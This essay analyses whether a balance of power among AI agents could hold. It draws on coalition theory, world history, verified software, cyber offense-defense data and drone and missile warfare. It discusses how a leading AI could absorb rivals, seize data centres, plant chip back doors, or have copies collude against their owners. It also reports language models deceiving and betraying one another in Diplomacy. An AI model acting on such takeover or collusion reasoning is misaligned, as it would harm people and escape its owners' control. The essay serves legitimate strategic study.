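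Suppose five agents hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the resources. The two largest together hold 55, so they could attack the other three and divide their resources. They would have to finish with exactly 50 each, because if either had more, it could absorb its partner. The leader would therefore gain 20 from the war. The three threatened agents can offer the leader the same 20 immediately, which leaves them with 25 in total. If the leader accepts, it has 50 and the other four together have 50. The leader can't beat the four together, and none of them will help it, because any further gain would let it absorb them all.

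An agent can bargain for its survival in this way if at least one winning coalition needs it. Even the smallest of the five meets this condition, since the agents with 30 and 15 have only 45 together but 55 with it. Being small is more dangerous under other distributions. With shares of 40, 35, 20 and 5, any two of the three larger agents have a majority, so the smallest never affects who wins and has nothing to bargain with.

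Now suppose the first of the five agents grows a little less than threefold relative to the others, to 55 per cent. The other four have 45 per cent between them. They can't win even if they all unite, and a gift to the leader won't protect them, because the leader can take everything anyway.

The model doesn't prevent that growth. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish a system in which no state risks losing its sovereignty from one in which shares of wealth and power change only because some economies do better than others. Even in the second kind, a leader can outgrow the rest. If it already has exactly half, growing slightly faster than the others ends the balance.

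The threshold of one half is sharp because the model leaves out luck. If smaller forces sometimes win, an agent with 55 per cent might hesitate to attack, and one with 45 per cent might take the risk.

### The record outside Europe

Most of the evidence for Waltz's theory came from the same European history that had suggested it. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, therefore looked elsewhere. Their eight case studies cover more than 2,000 years and include ancient Assyria, India and China, the Greek city-states, the rise of Rome, and the Americas before and after European conquest.

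The companion book by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), *The Balance of Power in World History*, explains how they judged the cases. An alliance counted as balancing only if it was meant to stop a state from dominating the whole system. A state that joined the strongest power against a local rival counted as siding with the strongest. They also checked whether states had tried to balance and failed, so that they could credit the theory for predicting behaviour even when it was wrong about the result. In their cases, the result "over and over again" was domination by one power.

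The book also surveys more than forty state systems over 7,500 years. Balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, and most systems moved towards domination by one power over time. Europe, where no single power came to dominate, was the exception. The most striking case is China, which the state of Qin unified in 221 BC. China later went through long periods of division, such as the Three Kingdoms, but each eventually ended in reunification. Oxford University Press overlooks these periods when it describes the earlier system of rival states as never having returned.

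Kaufman and colleagues count a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it, even if the others keep their own governments, so these figures don't mean that weaker states disappeared half of the time. Korea and Vietnam, for example, sent tribute to Ming China but mostly governed themselves. For an agent that cares about its boundaries, this arrangement is much better than being absorbed, although the stronger party decides how long it lasts.

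The theory does better within Europe. Jack Levy and William Thompson studied alliances among the European great powers since 1495 and found that coalitions tended to form against the leading land power once it had about a third of the great powers' military strength, but not against weaker leaders. At sea, however, Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that the more power was concentrated in the leading naval state, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it were. States more often allied with it. They attribute this to sea powers wanting access to markets more than other great powers' territory.

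An AI company that sells its services may resemble a sea power like Britain more than Napoleon's France. Its customers gain from trading with it, so they have little reason to unite against it. But Britain's navy could not occupy France, however large it grew, whereas an AI company might be able to turn its commercial lead into control of its customers. They might not foresee this while they were still benefiting from the trade.

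*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009) summarises a review essay which concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory, though a weaker version might hold. States often arm themselves and form alliances against a rising power, but this doesn't reliably stop it.

### Four ways a coalition can fail

Stopping the leader benefits every weaker agent, including those that didn't help, so each would rather save its strength and let the others fight. In the example with shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10, any one of the four weaker agents could stay out of the coalition and the other three would still outmatch the leader, with at least 45 against its 30. But if the agents with 25 and 20 both stay out, the remaining two have only 25 and lose.

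Distance strengthens the temptation to leave resistance to others. According to Kaufman and colleagues, states far from a rising power can expect its neighbours to resist it, since the neighbours are its next likely targets. AI agents connected to the same network might all be neighbours in this sense, which would give each of them more reason to help resist the strongest agent.

The leader can also deal with its opponents one at a time. Qin offered some rivals peace while it attacked others, and it bribed officials in rival states. It conquered the last six between 230 and 221 BC. Qi, which had stayed out of the fighting while the other five fell, surrendered last. An alliance of all six might have stopped Qin earlier. They had formed such alliances before, but these kept collapsing.

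Some states go further and join the side they expect to win. A weak state that can't affect the result may get better terms by submitting early, and a stronger one may hope for a share of the spoils. In 1812, Austria and Prussia, which had lost wars to Napoleon, supplied troops for his invasion of Russia. They changed sides the following year, after it failed. The coalition that took Paris in 1814 was the sixth against France in 22 years.

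It may also be unclear which state is the real danger. Around 201 BC, Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon, who was closer and seemed more threatening. Rome defeated Philip within a few years and controlled Greece about fifty years later. Agents that worry about the leading AI company might likewise give data and money to its nearest competitor and end up creating a stronger leader.

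It also helped Europe that new powers kept arriving from outside. Kaufman and colleagues mention Russia and the United States, which helped stop states at the centre of the European system from taking it over. New AI companies might play the same role if they can get enough chips, but there may be no such newcomers if a few existing agents already control most of them.

### When it is too late to balance

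A rising state becomes safer at first, because it can defend itself better. As it grows further, other states unite against it and it becomes less safe. Once no possible coalition could defeat it, opposition is pointless and the state is safe again. Fiammenghi uses this sequence in *A Neorealist Synthesis* to reconcile theories that expect states to seek as much power as possible with theories that expect them to stop when they have enough.

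The weaker agents can balance against the leader only during the middle stage. Suppose they start to organise when the leader has a third of all resources, as European states tended to, and can no longer win once the leader has half. The leader has to double its resources relative to theirs to get from a third to a half. This takes a little over seven years if it gains 10 per cent on them each year, which is less time than the coalitions against Napoleon needed to defeat him. It takes only a month if the leader doubles relative to them every month.

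Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that the United States had already reached the last stage. Its lead after the Cold War was so large that Wohlforth expected American dominance to be lasting and peaceful, and thought the main threat to it was that the United States might withdraw from world affairs. An alliance with the same total resources as the leader is still weaker, because its members have to agree on what to do. A state that tried to become strong enough to challenge the United States alone would probably frighten its neighbours first.

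As Wohlforth expected, the other great powers have not since formed a military alliance to match the United States. One reason may be that most of them do not fear for their existence. China has closed much of the gap, largely through its own growth. This suggests that among AI agents, a follower with room to grow could check the leader more than a coalition would.

The prediction of peace has been less accurate. *Unrest Assured* notes that Wohlforth counts a system as stable only if it is durable and peaceful. The United States remained dominant after 1999 while fighting long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, so a durable system is not necessarily peaceful.

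Oxford University Press reports that, besides force, lasting dominance among states also relied on legitimacy, common institutions and knowing where to stop. Chinese rulers, for example, didn't try to conquer Korea, Vietnam or Japan, with a few exceptions. A dominant AI might have less need for such restraint. Empires grew larger as administration improved, and conquerors gained most when they could easily use what they had taken. An AI that seized a data centre could run copies of itself there at once, without winning over the local population.

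### Copies, contracts and mergers

Counting AI agents may overstate the number of independent powers. Suppose the agents with 30, 20 and 10 per cent all run copies of the same model. If the copies side with one another against their owners, they form a bloc with 60 per cent, so the five agents only appeared to balance one another.

It is uncertain whether copies would do this. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that some language models could recognise text they had written and gave it higher marks than human judges thought it deserved. Favouring their own text is very different from joining a revolt. Copies with different owners also have different instructions, and may follow those instead. Still, agents that want a reliable coalition have a reason to use models from different developers.

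AIs that can inspect one another's code could overcome the temptation to leave the fighting to others. Each agent could run a program that joins the coalition if and only if enough of the others run the same program. Staying out would then make the coalition collapse, so an agent could no longer save its strength and still be protected. This works only if the agents can check that the code they are shown is the code that actually controls one another's machines.

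The leader could use the same technology to destroy the balance of power. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, the second-largest agent refuses to help the leader gain more than half of the resources because the leader would absorb it next. If the leader can make a binding promise not to, the second agent no longer has this reason to refuse. The leader, with 30, could promise the second agent, with 25, a permanent share of 30 in return for its help against the other three. The second agent would gain 5, the leader would end up with 70, and the others would lose everything.

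A merger would make such an offer even more convincing. Two AIs might replace themselves with a single successor that pursues both their goals, weighted by what each contributed, so neither would have to trust the other afterwards. But the first agents to merge with the leader would get the best terms. A leader with 30 per cent can pass half by merging with the agent that has 25, or with two of the smaller ones. Once it has 45, any one of the others would be enough, and they would have to compete to be chosen. Agents that expect this may hurry to accept an early offer, even if they would all have been better off refusing.

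A balance of power among AIs needs ways to make agreements binding and rules about which agreements are allowed. Competition law, for example, treats a merger between the two largest companies in an industry differently from a contract between two small ones.

### Would AIs want human allies?

Even if AIs hold one another in check, people may not benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that superintelligences would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. People can't reliably understand a superintelligence's code, so they can't tell whether it will keep a promise, and they can't offer it code of their own to inspect. Yudkowsky expected that a world with humanity and twenty superintelligences would naturally lead to an agreement among the twenty.

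Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more hopeful, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions and they think people could do the same among superintelligences. They also suppose that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome, whereas if many AIs survive, about a tenth of them should be on humanity's side. They accept that people could still die as bystanders in a war between AIs, and think having several AIs is safer only if lasting conflict is unlikely.

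The second argument depends on the AIs being independent. If each of ten AIs has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent if they are independent, but could be as low as 10 per cent if they are all copies of one model. Even one friendly AI may not be able to protect anyone if the other nine unite.

People could decide a conflict between two nearly equal AIs, but their help would make no difference if three AIs held 40, 35 and 20 per cent of the resources and people held the other 5. An AI that won with human help would no longer need it, so people would have to secure their position before the conflict ended.

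Yudkowsky's argument seems stronger for the distant future, when AIs could run the whole economy and people might have little to contribute. Today, people own the data centres, staff the power stations and control the courts, so an AI that wants allies has good reason to deal with them. People therefore have some time to set the terms on which AIs can cooperate, but they lose bargaining power as AIs take over these roles.

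### What language models do in groups

The closest thing to a test of balancing among AIs comes from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete to control pre-First World War Europe. A player wins by taking 18 of the 34 supply centres. Players negotiate in private and do not have to keep their promises.

In a 2025 project at the media company Every, Alex Duffy had language models play the game against one another. In one match, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning when OpenAI's o3 secretly organised a coalition against it. Claude Opus 4 had been Gemini's ally, but o3 persuaded it to change sides by promising a four-way draw, which the rules of the match did not allow. The coalition stopped Gemini, and o3 then betrayed Claude and won.

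The models united against the leader, as Waltz would predict, but their alliance only replaced one winner with another. That was a single match, and the models knew they were playing a game that somebody was supposed to win. Agents that want to live together indefinitely might behave differently.

Other experiments study free riding. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) repeatedly let language models contribute to a common fund and choose a version of the game in which they could pay to punish players who gave too little. Some ordinary models kept cooperation high, but OpenAI's o1 reasoning models often contributed little and benefited from what others gave. A coalition against a strong agent also needs its members to contribute to something that benefits everyone, so the result is a bad sign for such coalitions if more capable models are also better at spotting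 when they can leave the contributing to others. But it concerns particular models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ.

These experiments provide little evidence about agents of very unequal strength. In Diplomacy, six players start with three supply centres and the seventh with four, so even the strongest has less than a fifth of the centres the players hold. In the common-fund game, no player can take over the others. A more relevant test would start one agent with 30 per cent of the resources, let it grow past half, and record when the others unite, what the strongest agent offers them and whether they accept.

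## Does software security hold against a far more capable attacker?

A coalition may form too late or fall apart, so weaker agents would be safer behind boundaries that don't depend on allies. The Foresight programme looks for such boundaries in software that limits what each program can access and has no flaws for a cleverer attacker to find.

A chess grandmaster beats a beginner almost every time but can't move a pawn backwards, because skill doesn't change which moves are legal. The programme aims to make breaking into a computer impossible in the same way, whereas today it is only difficult.

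### Confining a program

Programs get this limited access through object capabilities. A capability is like a key that nobody can forge. It opens one object, such as a file, and determines what the holder may do with it. In *The seL4 Microkernel*, Heiser (2025) gives the example of Alice, who wants an untrusted program to process one of her files. She gives the program a capability to read that file and another to write its results to a second file. The program can't access anything else, because it holds no other capabilities.

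The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks each use of a capability. An attacker who finds a serious flaw in the kernel can take over the whole machine. The Linux kernel has about 20 million lines of code, which probably contain tens of thousands of bugs. The seL4 kernel, which Heiser helped to develop, has only about 10,000 lines, few enough for its developers to prove what all of them do.

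Their proof starts from a specification, a mathematical description of everything the kernel may do, and shows that the code never does anything else. Further proofs show that the compiled program matches the code, and that the specification protects data. In a correctly configured system, no program can read or change data without permission, or stop another program from using what it is entitled to. A computer checks every step. The proofs rule out any attack that works by making the kernel break its specification, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

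### What the proof takes for granted

The proofs assume that the hardware behaves as expected, the specification means what people think it means, and the proof checker is correct. Heiser worries least about the checker, because it relies on a small core that has checked many proofs in other fields. The specification is a bigger concern, since a kernel could match it exactly and still enforce the wrong rule.

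The proofs also leave out timing. A program can sometimes work out a secret from how long the machine takes to do something, without reading the secret directly. The talk *It's Time For Secure Operating Systems* (Heiser, 2025) described a new processor instruction that clears the traces one program leaves before the next one runs. On prototype processors it defeated all known attacks of this kind, but a more capable attacker might find new ones. At the time of the talk, the proofs did not cover the kernel's start-up code or machines with several processor cores.

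Proofs about hardware have similar limits. Researchers from Cambridge, Edinburgh, Arm and SRI International proved that the design of Morello, an experimental Arm processor, prevents software from forging capabilities. In the process they found three mistakes that would have broken this protection, and Arm corrected them before making the chip. But the proof doesn't show that the chip follows the design, and the team wrote on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that proving this was beyond the state of the art.

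No proof about software covers its human operators, whom an attacker might bribe, threaten or persuade. The seL4 proof also doesn't cover the programs that run on the kernel, such as file systems and network software. The kernel limits the damage these programs can do, but an attacker who takes over a program with permission to move money out of an account can move the money too. Heiser's group studied known Linux break-ins of the most severe kind and estimated that a small kernel would have prevented 29 per cent of them, made another 55 per cent less than critical, and left the other 16 per cent critical.

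### Fifty flaws

Nearly all software in use today has no such proof, so its safety depends largely on who finds its flaws first. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found that when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws, this tends to help attackers at first and defenders later.

In their model, a program has N flaws and nobody adds new ones. The attacker finds A flaws, while the defender finds D and fixes them at once. Neither side's discoveries depend on the other's. On average, the number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

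A × (N − D)/N

Suppose a program has 50 flaws, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If each side finds 5, the attacker has 4.5 usable flaws on average. If each finds 25, the attacker has 12.5. If each finds 45, the number falls back to 4.5 because the defender has missed so few. Similarly, the second half of a border wall adds much more protection than the first, because half a wall is nearly useless when attackers can go around it.

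An attacker may need only one flaw. If it finds each flaw with probability a, and the defender finds each with probability d, the chance that at least one of the 50 is open to attack is

1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^50

| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Chance that at least one flaw is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 39% |
| 10% | 10% | 99% |
| 99% | 99% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 90% | Over 99% |

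When attacker and defender are equally capable, better tools eventually make the defender fairly safe, although finding 99 per cent of the flaws is not enough. In the last row of the table, which is the one that matters for a decisive advantage, the defender finds 90 per cent of the flaws, which would be impressive today, but the attacker still has about five to choose from.

If an attacker can find every flaw in a piece of software, the defender is safe only if it has found them all too. To keep the chance of leaving a flaw open below 1 per cent, the defender would have to find at least 99.98 per cent of the flaws. A much weaker defender can't expect to do that by searching, so it needs software that had no flaws to begin with.

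### More attempts and better attempts

Attackers and defenders might not search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may find the same flaws more often than people do, which would help defenders. If both sides run the same tool and find the same 10 per cent of flaws, the attacker finds none that the defender has missed. Anthropic reports in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another.

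This overlap does little to help a defender that is far behind. If the attacker finds 99.9 per cent of the flaws, including all of the 90 per cent that the defender finds, about five flaws are still open to attack.

A superior attacker may also find kinds of flaws that the defender doesn't know how to look for. Modelling by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that tools which only speed up the search help defenders, because the flaws run out sooner. More creative tools that keep finding new flaws may do more harm than good. For example, a defender that has fixed all 50 known flaws is still exposed if the attacker finds ten of a new type.

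Several layers of defence have the same weakness. A few extra layers can offset a large increase in the number of attempts, but they help much less against an attacker that is far better at getting past each one. If an attacker must pass six barriers, each of which independently stops nine attempts in ten, one attempt in a million succeeds. If the attacker makes a thousand times as many attempts, three more barriers offset the increase. But an attacker good enough to pass each barrier nine times in ten gets through all six more than half the time, and through nine of them 39 per cent of the time.

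### Finding flaws is getting easier

By 13 November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software vulnerabilities published in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares this with about 48,000 in all of 2025, a figure from a different count. It reports that VulnCheck attributes most of the new flaws to AI-assisted searching.

The number of recorded vulnerabilities reflects how hard people are looking more than how dangerous software has become. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also attributes the growth to organisations clearing backlogs and to the first sustained scrutiny of many open-source projects. Most of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them. When a defender finds and fixes one, attackers lose it for good, as Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points out.

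### Fixing them takes longer

Large organisations seem to be keeping up better than small ones. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

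Many open-source projects have few people to do this work. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to look for flaws in critical software. By 2 November it had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which the company's public ledger marked 217 as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the project had added nearly 12,000 candidates since September but only 15 fixes.

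That comparison makes the backlog look worse than it is, because nobody outside the company had yet reviewed most of the candidates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 94 per cent of them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the count leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) later reported 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in open-source projects, which still leaves about seven in eight without a confirmed fix.

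Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A company that owns the code, employs the engineers and has the best models can fix its software much faster than a volunteer project. This matters for the balance of power because the agent most likely to pull ahead may also be the hardest to attack.

A patch protects only the people who install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin therefore expects AI to leave many users badly exposed before it favours defence in the long run. Even if a software maker fixes all 50 flaws in the example, a customer who has installed only 45 of the fixes is still exposed to the other five flaws.

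Organisations with small security teams are the customers most likely to lag in defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies to them Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that more investment by both attackers and defenders eventually favours defence. These organisations may never make the defensive investment that the result assumes.

### Attackers use few of the flaws

By mid-November, VulnCheck had listed 1,363 of the software flaws published in 2026 as exploited, or about 1.4 per cent. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives the same share for the first half of the year, down from 1.9 per cent a year earlier. Flaws found with AI tools were exploited no more often than others, at about 1.3 per cent (14 of 1,061).

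Attackers are getting faster at exploiting the flaws they choose. Cornelißen reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But The Next Web reports that about 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025.

Google's researchers keep a much smaller count of exploited flaws, which reached 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They attribute the rise to attacks on flaws that already had patches, not to a surge in attacks on secret ones (Greig, 2026, *Google*). AI can compare the old and new versions of a program and help attackers work out what the patch fixed. The delay before users install a patch has therefore become more dangerous, even though defenders are finding more flaws than ever.

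In early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation of software weaknesses rise in line with their discovery. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. None of the weaknesses involved were new, the agency said, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, partly because capable open models cost so little. Established security practices still worked, but organisations that neglected them had less room for error. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC also warned that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation.

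These figures mostly describe conflicts between attackers and defenders with similar tools. They give little reason to think a far more capable agent would also use only 1.4 per cent of flaws. Criminals leave most flaws alone partly because they have easier ways to make money, and an agent that wanted to disable all its rivals at once would have different needs. The figures also omit unnoticed attacks, and a far more capable attacker would presumably be good at hiding.

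*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and finds no single answer to which side AI will help. One advantage that seems particularly relevant here is that defenders decide how their systems are built. They can choose software that makes whole types of flaw impossible, leaving attackers to work with whatever flaws remain.

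### Proofs from a stronger AI

Proofs could give a weak defender software that holds against a far more capable attacker, but they have taken a lot of work. The original seL4 proof had 200,000 lines for about 10,000 lines of code, or roughly 20 to 1. At that rate, a proof for the Linux kernel would need 400 million lines. The seL4 proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, most of them written by hand. The main Morello proof took two people a total of two person-years, after almost as much preparation.

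AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce the work of proving that software meets its specification, and the weaker party wouldn't have to understand or trust that AI. A small checking program accepts a proof only if every step is valid, no matter who wrote it. If a much stronger rival offers Alice a patch, she should worry that it hides a new flaw. If the rival also supplies a proof that the patched program meets her specification, she can run the checker herself. This is one of the few cases where a less capable agent can safely use the work of a more capable one.

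Simpler software would also make proofs easier. Heiser's group is building an operating system called LionsOS out of small parts that run on seL4. In a LionsOS design for a payment terminal, the 15 parts that users have to trust average 210 lines of code each. By May 2025, the group had shown that automatic tools could verify a network driver, and it planned to prove the whole system correct within three years.

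Alice still has to get the specification right. People can state fairly precisely what a kernel must never do, but nobody knows how to write a full specification for an AI that negotiates contracts. If a stronger agent talks Alice's AI into a terrible deal, the software may have worked exactly as specified. Capabilities can at least limit the loss. If Alice lets her AI spend only £100 without asking her, a clever message can cost her at most £100.

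The proofs also have to be ready before the attack, as any defence does in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's timing model. Replacing most of the world's software could take years, but a leader in a fast takeoff may need only days or weeks. Agents that install secure software before takeoff begins would need no more time to prepare, at least against attacks that the proofs cover.

### When the attacker makes the chips

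Suppose all ten traders run software with perfect security proofs, but the tenth also makes everyone's chips. It could add a hidden back door to the chips and enter all nine rivals' machines. The proofs would still be valid, but only for chips without the back door. Buying from several chip makers would help, because the traders could run the same calculation on different chips and compare the answers. This would reveal a chip that gives wrong results, but not necessarily one that secretly copies data.

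An agent that controls the electricity supply can shut down a computer without breaking into its software. The seL4 kernel can guarantee that one program won't take another's share of the processor, but it can't keep the processor switched on. An agent that seizes a data centre can unplug the machines or tamper with the hardware, and the kernel's security proofs hold only if the hardware works correctly.

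Even then, the owners' encrypted files stay secret if the encryption is sound and the keys are somewhere else. The owners can also restore their programs from copies in other places if they have other machines to run them on. But an agent whose only computers are in that building can no longer act, however good its software was.

Secure software would still make such a conquest harder. With today's software, a single flaw might let the strongest agent secretly take over millions of machines with almost no extra effort per machine. If the software has no flaws and the chips work only as designed, the agent has to send people or robots to each site, which is slower and much easier to notice. The other agents would then have some warning, but they would need physical defences to act on it.

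## Do physical weapons favour attackers or defenders?

A proof can secure software because a program can affect the rest of the computer only through the kernel, which blocks anything the rules forbid. Nothing similar controls what can hit a physical object. A bomb can destroy a power station even if its owner follows every rule they agreed to, and chip factories and human bodies are vulnerable in the same way. Nobody can prove that they are safe from attack, because an attacker might use a weapon that doesn't exist yet.

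Software that enforces rules about the physical world must also rely on sensors. The Foresight Institute calls this the oracle problem, a term from blockchains. A proof can show that a program responds correctly to what a camera records, but not that the camera recorded what happened. Physical security therefore depends on the resources needed to attack and to defend.

### Jervis's two variables

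The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that two variables largely determine whether states can be safe without threatening one another. The first is the offense–defense balance, which for Jervis includes both the relative costs of offense and defense and whether a state with given weapons does better to strike first or to wait. The second is whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, which is easier with a fort than with an army that could either guard a border or cross it.

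| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others can't tell the weapons apart** | Even peaceful states behave like aggressors | Arms cause some alarm, but similar states can all be fairly safe |
| **Others can tell them apart** | Aggression is possible, but a build-up gives warning | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

Leaders can misjudge whether weapons favour attackers or defenders. Before 1914, most European governments expected attackers to win quickly, which gave each side a reason to strike first. Trenches and machine guns then stopped the attackers for years. Forecasts about weapons that AI might design are likely to be even less accurate.

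Jervis's more hopeful conclusions apply to states of roughly equal size. Suppose $1 of defence offsets $3 of attack. A trader with $100 to spend is safe from a rival with $200 but not from one with $400. Nine such traders have $900 between them, but if each defends only its own territory, the larger rival can use its full $400 against one at a time. An advantage for defence protects weak agents only from rivals up to a certain multiple of their size, and it protects them less if they can't share their defences.

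### Drones and robots

The best current evidence on drones comes from Ukraine. Russia's older attack drone, the Geran-2, has a piston engine and flies at up to 180 km/h. According to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026), Ukraine made it ineffective by tracking each drone with radar, microphones and cameras, then launching small electric interceptors that steered themselves for the last part of the flight.

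These interceptors cost about $1,000 each, according to *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026). Common estimates of a Geran-2's cost range from $20,000 to $50,000. Even if Ukraine needs three interceptors per drone, it spends $3,000 to destroy something worth at least $20,000. This comparison leaves out the cost of sensors and crews, and the damage from drones that get through. The United States and its allies, which lacked such interceptors, used billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days before asking Ukraine for help.

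Russia responded with jet-powered drones, whose faster engines were enough to reverse the cost advantage. It launched about 350 of them in June 2026 and 1,500 in July (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026, *A war of drones*). They cost several times as much to build as the earlier drones, but Ukraine's existing defences were largely ineffective against them. Shooting one down can cost up to $4 million (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine’s top war charity names only way to save*). If a jet drone costs $200,000, a defender who pays $4 million to shoot it down spends 20 times as much as the attacker.

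Ukraine has since regained much of its ability to shoot down drones. It shot down 55 per cent of jet drones in September, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). By early December the figure was 77.4 per cent, according to *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026). The later figure comes from Ukraine's General Staff, which has an interest in reporting success.

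Attackers can cancel out such an improvement by launching more drones. If Russia launches 1,500 jet drones in a month, 675 get through at the September rate and about 340 at the December rate. If it launches 3,000, about 680 get through at the December rate, and probably more, because the defenders may run out of interceptors. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, thinks Ukraine can design interceptors for the new drones fast enough but will struggle to mass-produce them cheaply, according to NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026).

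A lead in intelligence would matter too, because each new design works best before the other side adapts. Ukraine needed about half a year to stop most of the jet drones. A defender that needed six months to adapt would never catch up with an agent that introduced an equally disruptive design every month. The agent would still have to build each design in large numbers, so it would need flexible factories as well as good engineers.

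Interceptors are fairly easy to distinguish from offensive weapons, which is Jervis's second variable, since a small drone with a short range is little use for attacking distant cities. But a factory that makes them could probably switch to attack drones. There is much less evidence on ground robots. The Foresight Institute points out that someone who hacked millions of self-driving cars could use them as weapons, in which case an attacker wouldn't need to build any robots.

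### Missiles

Ukraine's defences are weakest against ballistic missiles, which arrive much faster than drones. *Ukraine’s sky has two kinds of threats now* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine stops most slow drones but is asking its allies for better ways to stop these missiles.

Stopping missiles is expensive. Suppose each interceptor has an independent 50 per cent chance of hitting its target. Firing five at each missile would stop about 97 per cent of them, so a defender facing 100 missiles would need 500 interceptors and still let about three through. If an interceptor costs as much as a missile, the defender spends five times as much as the attacker. The defender also needs interceptors near everything it wants to protect, because the attacker can choose its target. Industrial output therefore seems to matter most with current technology, although a large lead in intelligence might produce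 much cheaper interceptors, or missiles that evade them.

Missile defence looks purely defensive, but Jervis pointed out that between nuclear powers it can have the opposite effect, because it weakens deterrence.

### Engineered pathogens

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* compares weapons by what an attacker needs to make them. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas a biological weapon requires only a laboratory. A pathogen also copies itself as it spreads, so a biological attack depends more on the attacker's intelligence than on industrial output. An AI has no body to infect, so it doesn't face a human attacker's risk that the disease will spread back to their own people.

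Defenders need to produce a lot, because they have to protect many buildings and people. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, thinks they could do quite well. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which an AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, rapid testing so that infected people know to isolate could cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut the spread by a factor of 18, within his overall range of 10 to 20.

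Buterin concludes that no existing airborne disease could then spread, not even measles. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects about 15 others. An 18-fold reduction lowers this to 0.8, so outbreaks die out, but a 10-fold reduction leaves it at 1.5, and the disease keeps spreading. The conclusion therefore depends on the upper part of the range, and an engineered disease could be more contagious than measles.

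These estimates are speculative. Few places have adopted the measures, and nobody has tested them against an engineered pandemic. The measures have a large advantage on Jervis's second variable, whether defence can be distinguished from offence, because an air filter can't be used to attack anyone. Weapons research is harder to identify. The Foresight Institute notes that the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no means of checking whether states comply.

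### Atomically precise manufacturing

The most speculative case is a technology that would build objects atom by atom, like a very precise 3D printer. The Foresight Institute expects it to be many years away. It could make medical devices and cheap materials, but also swarms of billions of insect-sized drones.

There are no data on costs, and nobody knows whether attackers or defenders would gain more. A lead in intelligence would probably matter most at first, because designing the machines is the hard part. If the machines could then copy themselves from ordinary materials, the first agent to have them might soon produce the most too. Podcast host Rob Wiblin's interview with Buterin opens with this worst case, in which whoever first makes a leap such as nanotechnology quickly finds all the other improvements and takes over everything.

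Others would also struggle to tell what such machines were for, because the same equipment could make medicine and weapons on the same day. An inspector would have to watch it all the time.

### A shield with many owners

The Foresight Institute proposes an active shield against these weapons. Its sensors would watch for dangerous activity and encrypt what they record. They would work like a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts to explosives but reveals nothing else about a bag. Some face-recognition systems already process encrypted images and report only whether a suspect appears. A technique called a zero-knowledge proof might make it possible to verify that the system had kept to its agreed triggers, without exposing anyone's data.

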